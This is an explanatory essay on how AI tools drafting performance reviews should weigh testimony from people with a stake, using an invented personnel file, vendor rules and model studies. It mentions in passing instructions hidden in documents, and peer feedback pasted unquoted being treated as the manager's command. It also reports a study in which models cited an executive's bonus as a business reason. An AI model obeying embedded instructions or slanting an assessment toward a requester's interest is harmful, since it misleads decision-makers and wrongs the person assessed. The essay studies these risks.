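# How an AI drafting assessments of people should weigh testimony from interested parties

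## What the AI is given, what it drafts and who has an interest in the result

An *assessment* is a written judgment of a person that others will use to make a decision about them, for example on pay, promotion or discipline. The most familiar kind is the annual performance review. Managers have traditionally written it from memory, notes and comments from colleagues. Since 2025 several large employers have let them use a large language model (a *model*), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write the first draft. In a survey of 1,000 managers by Headway, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%, but it seems to have asked about drafting or revising reviews, so the figures may not be comparable.

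Most of the material for an assessment comes from people who know the person assessed, and many of them have a *stake* in it, meaning they could gain or lose depending on how it comes out. An employee who writes a self-evaluation would like a raise, and a colleague who sends feedback may want the same promotion. Anyone with a stake is an *interested party*, a term that implies no dishonesty. Interested parties often tell the truth, and sometimes they are the only people who saw what happened. A model therefore cannot simply discard what they write, but it also cannot copy their statements into the draft as fact.

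### From the file to the draft

The *file* is everything the model receives about the person assessed. Software assembles it from documents that a manager picks or that the software pulls from the employer's systems, then puts the text into the model's *context*, which is the text available to a model when it produces an answer. The context also holds the manager's request and instructions from the company that built the tool, such as which criteria to cover and how long to write. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for how its models behave, describes this input as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source: OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the model itself or a program such as a search tool. The model then produces the draft one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the context and the draft so far.

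Nothing in that procedure checks whether a claim is true. Unless the builder has connected the model to a ticket system or a calendar, the file is all it has on the employee's year. It may have to reduce many pages of other people's statements to one, which means leaving most of them out, merging those that overlap and deciding how to handle those that conflict. It also has to choose how to word each statement it keeps, and small differences matter. "Cut costs by a fifth" and "reports having cut costs by a fifth" can both come from the same line of a self-evaluation, but only the second shows the reader whose claim it is.

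The file an AI is given usually mixes testimony and records. *Testimony* is a statement that a person offers as true, such as a peer's remark that someone is hard to work with. A *record* is a log, message or document that nobody wrote to influence the assessment. The model receives both as plain text and can distinguish them only by their content and any labels the builder attached. A tool that strips out authors' names and document types therefore removes much of what the model needs to tell a rival's confident claim from a line in a database.

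### Drafting and deciding

Employers that have adopted these tools mostly let the model write the assessment but have a person make the final judgment. JPMorgan Chase lets supervisors use an internal chatbot to write reviews but forbids them to use AI to assign performance scores or make pay or promotion decisions, according to a Bloomberg story in Carrier Management (2025). The bank warns in its guidelines that the technology is "not a substitute for human judgment."

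Citi automates more of the work. Its tool, Citi Performance Assist, launched in October 2025, gathers information about an employee from the bank's systems and writes a first draft of the manager's evaluation, according to Patricia Gould, the bank's head of total rewards, who spoke to HR Dive. Managers remain responsible for the final text. Staff can refuse to have their manager use AI on their review, and fewer than 1% have done so. Gould takes this as a sign that staff are comfortable with the tool, but they may also be unaware of the option or reluctant to stand out. Employees with access to the bank's AI tools can also use them to draft their self-evaluations, so AI can now help write both the employee's case and the manager's response to it.

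At Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a tool called PRIME turns notes from case leaders, who run client projects, into structured feedback that the leaders then edit. BCG's *A Promise That Brings AI to Life Responsibly* reports that PRIME saves about 27,000 hours a year over some 65,000 forms, or roughly 25 minutes a form. A second tool, ChatPDG, helps managers in functions such as HR and marketing with year-end reviews, and they report saving an average of 80 minutes per review.

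These tools set the model different tasks. PRIME works from a case leader's notes and returns the draft to the same case leader, who can see at once whether it distorts the notes. A tool that gathers material from many authors has to weigh their accounts against each other, and the manager who gets the draft may never have read the originals. Financial Planning's *Citi looks to AI to help bosses write performance reviews* reported that Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, has likened the bank's use of AI to the arrival of the dishwasher, which washes differently from a person but still delivers a clean plate. But a fair review is harder to recognize than a clean plate, especially for a manager who has not seen the material behind it.

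Some products issue a verdict, or come close. Talent Signal, from the payroll company Rippling, goes well beyond drafting. It analyzes a new hire's output over the first 90 days, such as code or the handling of customer queries, and labels the person "high potential," "typical" or "pay attention." A manager can agree or disagree by giving a thumbs up or down. Because Talent Signal works from the output itself, it largely avoids the problem of interested testimony.

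Even if AI is banned from assigning scores, it can still influence them, because whoever assigns the score will often read the draft first. By then the model has already chosen which criticisms to keep and how firmly to state them. The Bloomberg story mentions experimental studies in which people with AI tools often left the analysis to the AI and relied less on their own judgment. Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews*, adds that fluent drafts make poor information harder to detect: "AI simply makes all narratives sound equally convincing." Dellarocas, a professor of information systems at Boston University, would have AI retrieve memos and project documents, link each one to its source and never generate a rating. Employees would see this material first and choose which pieces go into their review. That last step fits poorly with the aim of replacing storytelling with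 evidence, because it lets the person with the most to gain select the evidence.

### Personio's published rules

Personio, a maker of HR software, publishes the order in which its tool ranks one kind of feedback against another, so it is possible to follow its choices in some detail. The tool, AI Performance Summaries, condenses what others have written about an employee over the previous 12 months, and a supervisor can open the result while writing a manager review. It draws on written comments and ignores ratings. Personio gives the order of relevance as:

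1. the most recent manager review
2. upward reviews (by people who report to the employee)
3. peer reviews
4. continuous feedback (comments that arrive outside the formal reviews)
5. performance notes
6. less recent manager reviews

The tool also gives newer feedback more weight than older feedback. It excludes self reviews and produces nothing until it has at least three reviews, pieces of feedback or notes. It uses only what the person viewing the summary has permission to see, so two viewers may get different summaries of the same employee.

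Personio gives three reasons for putting the latest manager review first on the list. It says the review "reliably incorporates the rich, integrated view that managers have" of an employee's performance, lets managers refer back to it, and shows more senior managers what the direct manager thought. Only the first reason concerns accuracy, and Personio offers no evidence for it. The section on feedback from peers and managers addresses how reliable managers' ratings are. Personio gives no reason for leaving out self reviews.

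None of these rules depends on who stands to gain. The order goes by type of document, so a peer review from a rival for promotion ranks the same as one from a colleague with no stake in the result. Excluding self reviews removes the boasts of the most obvious interested party, but it also removes any account of work that nobody else saw. The section on self-evaluations discusses whether the exclusion is worthwhile. The minimum of three applies to documents, not authors, so as worded, three notes by one manager would satisfy it.

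The latest manager review comes first in a summary that the same manager may read while writing the next review, so an early misjudgment can come back looking like accumulated opinion. As partial protection, Personio lets readers click on each theme in the summary to see the original comments behind it, and tells customers that the summaries should support the manager's judgment and not be the only input to a decision.

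### What the developers ask of their models

A company that sells an HR tool often builds it on another company's model, and the model's developer may have published its own expectations about how the model should treat text from different people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model, Claude, to behave. It distinguishes *principals*, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, operators (businesses and individuals that build on Claude) and users. Documents that a user shares or a search returns are "conversational inputs." Claude should treat any instructions in them as information and use good judgment about how far to trust their content. For example, Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be skeptical of a low-quality website. People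 who are not principals still matter. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

OpenAI reaches much the same rule by ranking the sources of instructions. The December 18, 2025 version of the *Model Spec* puts OpenAI's own fixed rules and system messages first, followed by the developer, the user and a set of default guidelines. Quoted text, untrusted text and tool outputs have "No Authority," and the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them. But a command in *unquoted* text in a user's message counts as the user's own, so if a developer pastes peer feedback straight into the manager's message, the model may treat instructions in that feedback as the manager's. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again on August 18, 2026, but none of the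 changes described in its *Model Release Notes* concerns the authority of quoted text.

These rules about authority cover commands, and an interested party rarely needs to give one. (Someone could hide an instruction to the model inside a document, which the section on persuasive wording discusses.) A colleague who writes that an employee is careless isn't telling the model to do anything. The model still has to judge how far to believe the remark, and for that it has broader principles from the developers, which are good judgment from Anthropic and truthfulness and objectivity from OpenAI.

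OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults, which users and developers can override only by explicit instruction. Under that rule, a manager should not be able to get a slanted draft by dropping hints, but asking for one outright might work, and the person assessed would probably never see the request. OpenAI also describes the *Model Spec* as a target that its models do not yet fully reflect, so an employer would still have to test what a given model does with a given file.

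### An invented file

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. R. leads a customer-support team and is seeking the only open senior post. A model has to draft an assessment of R. for the people deciding who gets the post, using a file of seven documents.

| Document | Author | Content | Author's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | R. | "I cut resolution time by 30%" | Wants the senior post |
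| Peer feedback | P. | Criticism of R. | Wants the same post |
| Peer feedback | Q. | Praise of R. | Is R.'s friend and needs a reference from R. |
| Complaint | S. | R. shouted at S. in a meeting | Received a low rating from R. |
| Reply to the complaint | R. | Denial | Wants the post and wants the complaint to fail |
| Manager's review | M. | M.'s view of R.'s work | Has a bonus that depends on the team |
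| Ticket log | Support system | Resolution time fell from 10.0 to 8.2 hours | None |

Five people wrote six of these documents, and all five have a stake in the result. The ticket log is the only record. It shows a fall from 10.0 to 8.2 hours, which is 18%; a 30% cut would have brought the figure down to 7.0. The log does not show whether R. caused the fall, and it has no bearing on what happened in the meeting. R. is the *respondent* in that matter, the person a complaint is about, and the file holds only S.'s and R.'s accounts of it.

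The AI can't tell who is wrong from what each person stands to gain or lose. P. would gain from a bad assessment of R. but may still be right about every detail. S. has a reason to resent R., but a team lead who shouts at people gives them that kind of reason.

Personio's ordering would put M.'s review first, regardless of what M.'s bonus depends on. If S. had made the accusation in an upward review instead of a complaint, it would rank above the feedback from both P. and Q. R.'s 30% would be left out along with the self-evaluation. The summary draws only on written feedback, so the 18% would also be left out unless somebody had copied it from the log into a review or a note.

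If M. is using the tool, M. is a principal in Anthropic's sense, and the model should generally follow M.'s instructions about length, format and criteria. But M.'s opinion of R. is still testimony from someone with a bonus at stake, and M.'s authority over the task does not make it more reliable.

Suppose the draft includes this sentence: "R. cut resolution time by 30%, although several colleagues have raised concerns about R.'s conduct." It contains no score or recommendation, so a rule like JPMorgan's would allow it. But it states as fact a figure that does not match the log, and the "several colleagues" are one person with a grievance and one rival, whose criticism may not have been about conduct. Someone choosing between R. and P. for the senior post could not tell from the sentence that P. was one of those colleagues.

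## Finding out what each author stands to gain, and whether models notice

People adjust their trust in a statement to what they think the speaker knows and wants. Psychologists call this *vigilance*. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, report that most research on vigilance has dealt with what the speaker knows. Newer work on motives has found that people look at a speaker's intentions (whether the speaker wants to help or exploit the listener) and incentives (whether the speaker would gain from deceiving the listener).

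*Under the Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents given bad advice that the section on working methods discusses, cites evidence that people track how accurate their informants are, and that children learn to do so remarkably early. But *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites research on receivers who trust messages too much even though they know the sender's incentives. A manager who knows that P. wants the same post as R. may still believe most of P.'s feedback. It therefore helps to write down what each author stands to gain before anyone starts on the draft.

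### What to record about each author

The model, or the software around it, should go through the file and record four things about the author of each document:

1. what the author gains or loses depending on how the assessment comes out
2. whether that pushes the assessment up or down
3. what the author could have seen or otherwise known at first hand
4. whether the author wrote the text to influence the result

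The direction of a stake matters because a stake is a reason to doubt only the statements that serve it. If P. praised the way R. handled a difficult customer, P.'s rivalry with R. would make the praise more believable. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that a statement against the speaker's expected position can gain credibility when the speaker loses something by making it, though it does not always do so. Praise from P. is weak evidence if P. loses nothing by giving it, since a rival might add a small compliment to make the surrounding criticism look balanced.

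Whether an author saw the events and whether the author has a motive to distort them are separate doubts that call for different remedies. Q. may be honest about R. but may never have watched R. run a meeting, in which case the model needs to hear from someone who has. S. reports being in the meeting, but a grievance may have colored S.'s account, so the model needs another witness who has no grievance. If a draft called both statements "possibly biased", its reader wouldn't know what to check.

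Models tend to blur a similar distinction. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* examined the reasons that models wrote for their ratings of arguments. The models mixed doubt about whether the named source had really made an argument with judgment of the argument itself, without stating any connection between the two. Separate entries for knowledge and motive at least make that kind of mixing easier to spot.

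The fourth item depends on when and why somebody wrote the text. An email that P. sent in March to sort out a missed handover is a record, even though P. wrote it. If P. quotes one line of it in December's peer feedback, the email is still a record, but P.'s choice of which line to quote doesn't count as one.

### The stakes in R.'s file

For the invented file, the entries look like this:

| Document | Stake | Pushes the assessment | What the author could have seen | Written to influence the result? |
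|---|---|---|---|---|
| R.'s self-evaluation | Wants the senior post | Up | R.'s own work and the team's figures | Yes |
| P.'s feedback | Wants the same post | Down | Unknown | Yes |
| Q.'s feedback | Is R.'s friend and needs a reference from R. | Up | Unknown | Yes |
| S.'s complaint | Received a low rating from R. | Down | The meeting | Yes, at least the result of the complaint |
| R.'s reply | Wants the post and wants the complaint to fail | Up | The meeting | Yes |
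| M.'s review | Has a bonus that depends on the team | Unclear | R.'s results, perhaps not the meeting | Yes |
| Ticket log | None | Neither way | Resolution times, not their causes | No |

M.'s entry is the hardest to fill in. If the bonus rewards good figures, M. has a reason to present the team and its leader as successful. But if R. gets the senior post, M. may lose the person who produces those figures, which is a reason to praise R. a little less. Nobody can tell from the stake alone which reason is stronger, so the entry should be marked "unclear", with both reasons listed.

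The file also doesn't show whether P. or Q. ever worked closely with R. This may matter more than their motives, since a rival who shares an office with R. could be a better witness than a neutral colleague in another building.

S.'s entry needs dates. If R. gave the low rating before the meeting, S. had a grievance in advance. If R. gave it after S. complained, the rating may be R.'s retaliation and says little about why S. complained. (The section on complaints discusses the motives that people attribute to whistleblowers.)

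The people whose work the ticket log tracks have a stake in what it records, even though the log itself has none. A team that knows its managers watch resolution time can close tickets early and reopen them under new numbers. The log would still be the best evidence in the file on resolution time, and adding a count of reopened tickets would make it better.

### When the file does not reveal a stake

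In a real file, much of the stake column would be empty. Colleagues who give feedback seldom mention that they have applied for the same job, the list of applicants may be in a recruitment system that the drafting tool can't read, and most employers keep no list of friendships. The tool's builder can supply some of the missing information, such as reporting lines and who has rated whom. The model should ask the person who requested the draft, or HR, for the rest, and enter "unknown" if nobody answers.

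An empty entry is worse than "unknown" because the model may treat it as "none." A colleague who mentioned a rivalry would then get less trust than one who kept quiet about theirs.

Evidence from advertising suggests that inferring an author's stake from the wording works poorly when the author tries to hide the purpose of the text. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) tested a small classifier trained to spot advertisements inside chatbot answers. The classifier caught 1,785 of 1,904 advertisements (94%) in a reference set, but only 1,355 of 1,904 (71%) when newer language models wrote covert advertisements with emotional appeals. Peer feedback isn't advertising, and a large model might do better than a small classifier. But a colleague who wants to disguise a motive can now get help from the same kind of model that wrote those advertisements. A model could also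 wrongly infer a stake from an angry tone, which may come from someone with no stake who saw something bad.

Asking authors about their own interests is of limited help, because a declaration of having no stake is testimony too. The entry for an author who makes one should read "says none." *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had several models look for conflicts of interest in papers on microbes and cancer. Some answers questioned ordinary funding: GPT-5 Nano flagged university funding as a potential concern, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged a possible indirect commercial interest because private laboratories had contracts with the US National Cancer Institute. Yet the models, GPT-5 Nano above all, often cited a paper's own declaration of no conflict as a reason for their answer, which meant accepting the word of the people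 whose interests were in question.

### Three experiments on motives

Recording an author's stake is useful only if the model takes it into account. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues tested whether models do so in three experiments, each using text closer to ordinary writing than the last.

The first experiment compared advice with information that the speaker had not meant to share. Two players each estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. Player 1 saw 20 easy pictures, and Player 2 saw 20 harder ones with the same answers. After guessing, Player 2 received either a number that Player 1 had offered as advice or the answer that Player 1 had actually given, which Player 2 had "spied," and could then revise the guess. Under some payoff rules both players won if either was right, while under others only the more accurate player won. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet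 played both roles.

Both models moved less toward an answer given as advice than toward one they had spied on, as people had in the original version of the game. They also moved less when the players were competing, and competition affected them more than it affected people. When asked to reason in writing before answering, the models moved further toward Player 1's number. In three of the four comparisons they moved more than 60% of the way, compared with 34% for people who received advice and 37% for people who spied.

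The result is encouraging for drafting, because advice differs from a spied answer much as testimony differs from records. However, Player 2's instructions stated explicitly that advice "does not have to be honest" and that spying always revealed Player 1's true guess, whereas a personnel file comes with no such warning.

The second experiment varied who was speaking and what they stood to gain. In the finance version, the speaker recommended a credit card and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The speaker was the listener's romantic partner, close friend or neighbor, or a stranger, giving 16 combinations. A medical version had doctors who had received up to $10,000 from the maker of a drug they prescribed, and a property version had estate agents on commissions of 1% to 20%. For each combination, the model rated from 0 to 100 how good the offer was, how much the speaker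 would value the reward, and how much the speaker cared about the listener's well-being.

Wu and colleagues then put the model's own ratings of reward and care into a formula for how a rational listener treats a motivated speaker, which the next section explains. They correlated the formula's predictions with the model's ratings of the offer. A correlation of 1 means that the two rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 means that they were unrelated. The score therefore measures whether a model's ratings of the offer are consistent with its own view of the speaker, not whether that view is right.

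GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.911, followed by Llama 3.3-70B (0.876), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.845) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.788). These four also agreed closely with human judgments, with correlations above 0.92. Models built to reason at length before answering did worse: o3-mini scored 0.716, o1 0.705 and DeepSeek-R1 0.326. Gemma 3-4B, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.288.

DeepSeek-R1's average combines very different scores for two roles. It scored 0.793 when the model itself was the listener and −0.141 when it was helping a user who had received the recommendation. The second score means that the stated stakes had no sensible effect on its ratings. The scores of o1 and o3-mini also fell by about 0.1 in the assistant's role. A model that drafts for a manager is in that role too, so a test that addresses the model as the listener may overstate how well it will do when drafting.

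The second experiment also made the stakes very obvious. Each question named the speaker and the exact sum, and all 16 combinations appeared in a single conversation, so little else changed from one question to the next.

The third experiment removed that help. It used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names taken out. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B received the video's title, the channel's description and the transcript of the message. Each model rated the product, the value of the deal to the YouTuber and the YouTuber's concern for viewers. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational formula never exceeded 0.190, and it was slightly negative in two.

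Transcript length seems to be part of the reason. In most comparisons, the formula fitted a model's ratings better for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest. For GPT-4o under one prompt, the correlation was 0.386 for the shortest quarter and −0.001 for the longest. Personnel files are often much longer than a sponsorship message, and the clue to an author's stake may be in a different document from their statement.

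Wu and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives." All 12 correlations rose, eight of them by a statistically significant amount. The best result was GPT-4o's rise from −0.006 to 0.312, but even then the formula accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

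They also tried two other sentences on GPT-4o, one asking what the speaker was trying to achieve and the other asking whether the recommendation might be biased. The original sentence did better in seven of eight comparisons, which suggests that a builder should name intentions and incentives explicitly rather than just tell the model to watch out for bias.

The correlations could be low even if the models did not believe the advertisements. Every speaker in the set had a sponsor, and the models had to guess what each deal was worth, so they may have had little real variation in motive to respond to. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the models may have considered the speakers' competence, which the formula leaves out. Still, the contrast with the second experiment is large, and the real messages resemble a personnel file more than the credit-card questions do.

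### Newer models

The models that Wu and colleagues tested are now well out of date. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) used the same models. It moved the three experiments into language teaching, with tutors in place of friends and estate agents, and reported that a prompt built around the tutor's motives raised the correlation with a rational model to 0.937. But its baseline scores for all ten models are identical to Wu and colleagues' to three decimal places, although the task was supposedly different. Its baseline scores for real teaching materials match those for Wu and colleagues' YouTube messages just as exactly. Separate measurements would not agree so closely, so the paper can't count as independent evidence, and its reported improvement deserves little weight.

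The closest test on newer models comes from two researchers at Amazon. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. The model had to give its own estimate. In some versions the chat hinted that a source had an interest in the matter. The researchers measured reliance on one source, an analyst, with the index

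(model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the average of the other three sources and 1 if it matches the analyst's figure. For example, if the analyst puts a company's customer retention at 75% and the other three average 46%, an estimate of 60.5% gives an index of 0.5.

Hints about interests moved the index by 0.018 on average, and by 0.056 when the analyst alone disagreed with the others. The index moved by 0.445 when the analyst described a plausible method with statistics instead of just stating the figure. In the retention example, the description accounts for a shift of about 13 percentage points, and the hints for less than 2.

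Many of the hints were obscure, so the results don't establish that the models ignored stakes. The venture-capital analyst added "Same model I built when I sourced them," which reveals an interest only to a reader who knows that *sourcing* means bringing a deal to the firm. In the public-health version, the analyst mentioned that the same model had predicted an earlier surge before the state's system caught it. That is a credential, so trusting the analyst more because of it would be reasonable. Some hints were clearer, such as one about an advertising agency that had used its results to pitch for double the fee. The experiment shows that models made little of interests mentioned in passing, but not how they would treat an explicit statement such as "P. has applied for the same post."

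A plain label may work better. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a "Sponsored" tag made AI shopping agents less likely to choose a product. The agents and the task were different, so the comparison is rough, but it supports writing an author's stake next to their name instead of leaving the model to infer it.

Even a clear label may not change the draft, because a model can understand a fact about a source but not use it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) showed this for facts about reliability. They gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had been right more often in the past. They asked each model which source had the better history and, in a separate request, which account it supported. Then they swapped the two histories. A model that relied entirely on past accuracy would reverse its choice every time, for an effect of 100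 points.

| Model | Picked out the more reliable source | Effect of swapping the histories on its choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All six models identified which source had the better history, but they ranged from relying on that history completely to ignoring it. Full reversal isn't necessarily ideal, since other evidence in a scenario may deserve some weight. But an employer can't establish that a model accounts for stakes by asking it to list them, because the model might list them perfectly and then write the same draft it would have written anyway.

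Telling a model how to weigh evidence can help. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models a structured list of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. The principle increased the effect of source history by 39.2 and 47.2 points in the two larger models, while the smallest showed no comparable change. A drafting assistant should therefore probably get a rule for using the table of stakes along with the table itself. However, the experiment varied sources' past accuracy, and models may treat motive differently.

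*Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) looked at speakers with an obvious motive. Seven models read transcripts of sales calls and judged whether each deal met the customer's budget and deadline. In 31 cases, the sales representative's assurance contradicted the company's own price list or installation policy. The models accepted between 87% and 97% of these deals. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the newest, accepted 29.

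In all 100 calls, the representatives said the deadline was feasible, though in 12 it wasn't. They said the order fitted the budget in 19 of the 23 calls where it didn't (83%) and in 57 of the 77 where it did (74%). Someone who knew those figures would have learned nothing useful from the assurances.

But the models saw one transcript at a time, without the price list or policy, and the task seems to have given them little room to answer that the transcript couldn't settle the matter. Balakavi, who works at the company AmpUp, also acknowledges that the design does not prove the assurances caused the errors. Nobody tested the same calls with the assurances removed.

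Giving GPT-4o-mini the missing price list and policy helped it find more of the real faults, but also led it to report many that didn't exist. It named exactly the right set of faults in 41 of 100 cases with the transcript alone, and in 18 with the records added. A similar model drafting R.'s assessment might notice that the ticket log contradicts the 30% figure, but also doubt claims that nothing in the file contradicts.

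None of these experiments used a personnel file. There appears to be no preprint study that keeps a file's text the same and changes only what one author stands to gain, though a journal may have published one. Researchers could easily run such a study by giving a model P.'s criticism of R., attributed once to a rival for the post and once to a colleague with no stake, and comparing the drafts. Until someone does this with current models, any account of how they treat rivals and friends in performance reviews is a guess based on experiments with sales calls, advertisements and workplace chats.

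### When the manager has the stake

The person who asks for a draft can be an interested party too. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested models that advised executives whose pay depended on the advice. In one trial, a chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was $30,000 short. Ending a research program would save $75,000. In its reasoning, the model calculated that the cut would secure the bonus, then addressed the long-term cost.

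*Loyalty Capture* reports that models can mention such a bonus openly and offer it as a business reason for a recommendation, when they ought to treat it as an interest to set aside. It cautions that this doesn't show a model recognizing a conflict and hiding it, but the effect on a draft is much the same either way. If M. tells the model that the team's bonus depends on keeping R. where R. is, the model may treat that as a business need and write a less favorable assessment of R.

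M. is also the person the model would normally ask about missing stakes. That is reasonable for P. and Q., since M. may well know that P. has applied for the post. But someone else, such as HR or M.'s own manager, should fill in the entry for M.

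## How far to discount a statement by someone with a stake

A table of stakes shows who has a reason to distort the truth, but not how much less to believe them. *Discounting* a statement means letting it change one's belief less than the same statement would if it came from someone without a stake. The right discount depends mainly on how likely the person would have been to make the statement if it were false, and probability theory gives a way to calculate it.

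### Bayes' rule

Suppose P., R.'s rival, writes that R. often leaves handovers unfinished. Before reading this, the reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. Assume P. would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, since a rival might describe one bad handover as a habit. These probabilities, like those in all the worked cases below, are illustrative.

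Suppose there are 200 files like this one, with the claim true in 100 and false in 100. P. makes the claim in 90 of the files where it is true and in 30 of those where it is false. The claim is therefore true in 90 of the 120 files that contain it, so the reader should now believe it with probability 0.75.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so even odds are 1 and a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. The rule is

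odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the author is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. For P. it is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. Dividing odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, so odds of 3 become 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that the claim is true, given the statement, equals P(true) × P(statement if true) ÷ P(statement). The probability that the claim is false, given the statement, has the same denominator, so dividing the first probability by the second cancels P(statement).

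| Author of the claim | Would make it if true | Would make it if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague with no stake | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.95 |
| Rival who might exaggerate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Rival who would write it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 |

The discount for P.'s rivalry is the difference between 0.95 and 0.75. P.'s claim would deserve no weight only if P. were equally likely to make it whether or not it was true. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal "neutral". Few colleagues are that indifferent to the facts, because some are honest whatever they stand to gain and others worry that somebody will check. A stake is therefore usually a reason to give a statement less weight, but seldom a reason to ignore it.

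The starting odds matter too. If R.'s handover notes look complete and the reader gives P.'s claim only a 0.2 chance beforehand, the same statement raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 0.43, so the claim is still more likely false than true.

### Statements against interest

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example in which P. praises the way R. handled a difficult customer. A rival might mention this with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.02 if it were false. That likelihood ratio of 15 raises belief from 0.5 to 0.94. P. probably wouldn't have mentioned it even if it had happened, but that doesn't weaken the evidence, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

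Economists who study communication between people with different interests use the same idea. In *Lecture 4* of the notes for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) remarks that someone with a reason to exaggerate upward can credibly "confess" to being at the very bottom of the scale, since nobody would pretend to be there.

The ratio of 15 applies only if the praise goes against P.'s interests. For a compliment added only for balance, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.15, giving a ratio of 2 and a belief of 0.67. "Always friendly" could easily be such a compliment, but specific praise for a skill that the senior post requires is hard to explain that way. The same test applies to R.'s admissions in the self-evaluation. Admitting that the backlog doubled in spring could lose R. the post, while admitting to being a perfectionist could not.

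### When two authors agree

Suppose S., who received a low rating from R., also reports unfinished handovers. If S.'s statement also has a ratio of 3 and S. formed the view independently, the reader can multiply the two ratios to get 9, which raises belief from 0.75 to 0.90. Two statements from people with a stake can together be nearly as convincing as one from a colleague with no stake.

But if S. is only repeating what P. said over lunch, S. would have written the same thing whether or not it was true, so the ratio for S.'s statement is 1 and belief stays at 0.75. Corroboration has to come from a source that did not get the claim from the first author.

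Often the reader can't tell whether S. copied P. If there is an even chance of copying, S. would make the same claim as P. with probability 0.95 if it were true (half of 1 plus half of 0.9) and 0.65 if it were false (half of 1 plus half of 0.3). The ratio is 1.46, which raises belief in the claim to 0.81. An unusual phrase or the same wrong date in both texts suggests copying. A shared correct detail is a much weaker sign, because two people who watched the same event would both report it. The simplest remedy is to ask each author how they know.

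Copying can be harder to see. M. may have based a paragraph of the manager's review on P.'s complaints, in which case the review adds no new evidence about handovers. The reader's starting odds may also come from R.'s reputation, which P. has helped shape for years, so combining those odds with P.'s statement would count P. twice.

A shared motive can make statements dependent even when nobody copies. If R. gave a whole team low ratings, its members might all exaggerate the same fault, and ten statements from them would count for far less than multiplying by 3 ten times would imply. Agreement between people with opposed motives is more useful. If S. and R. both say they argued about the rating at the meeting, that is good evidence that they did, because it is hard to find a motive that would lead both to invent it.

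A drafting tool that merges overlapping comments into "several colleagues mention handovers" discards the information needed for any of this. It should record who made each claim and where each person got it.

### Weighing the author's reward against the author's goodwill

So far the probabilities have come from nowhere. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, derive them from what the speaker wants. They assume that a speaker who recommends something cares about

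λ × (listener's benefit) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's benefit)

where λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1. A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, and one with λ = 0 only about their own reward. The speaker tends to say whatever will lead the listener to the action with the highest total, though the formula leaves room for mistakes. The listener then reasons backward. How likely was this speaker to recommend the option if it was good for me, and how likely if it was bad? Those are the two halves of a likelihood ratio. This is also the formula that Wu and colleagues used to score language models.

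In a simplified case, promoting R. is worth +1 to the employer if R. suits the post and −1 if not. Q. can recommend R. or stay silent. If Q. recommends R., the employer promotes R., and if Q. stays silent, everyone gets 0. Q. recommends R. with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2T)), where T is the total for recommending. This probability is 0.5 when T is 0 and 0.88 when T is 1.

If Q. gives the employer's benefit and their own equal weight (λ = 0.5) and gains 1 from R.'s promotion, T is 1 when R. suits the post and 0 when R. does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.5 = 1.76, and belief that R. suits the post rises from 0.5 to 0.64. Other values give the following results:

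| How much Q. cares about the employer (λ) | Belief if Q. gains nothing | Belief if Q. gains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

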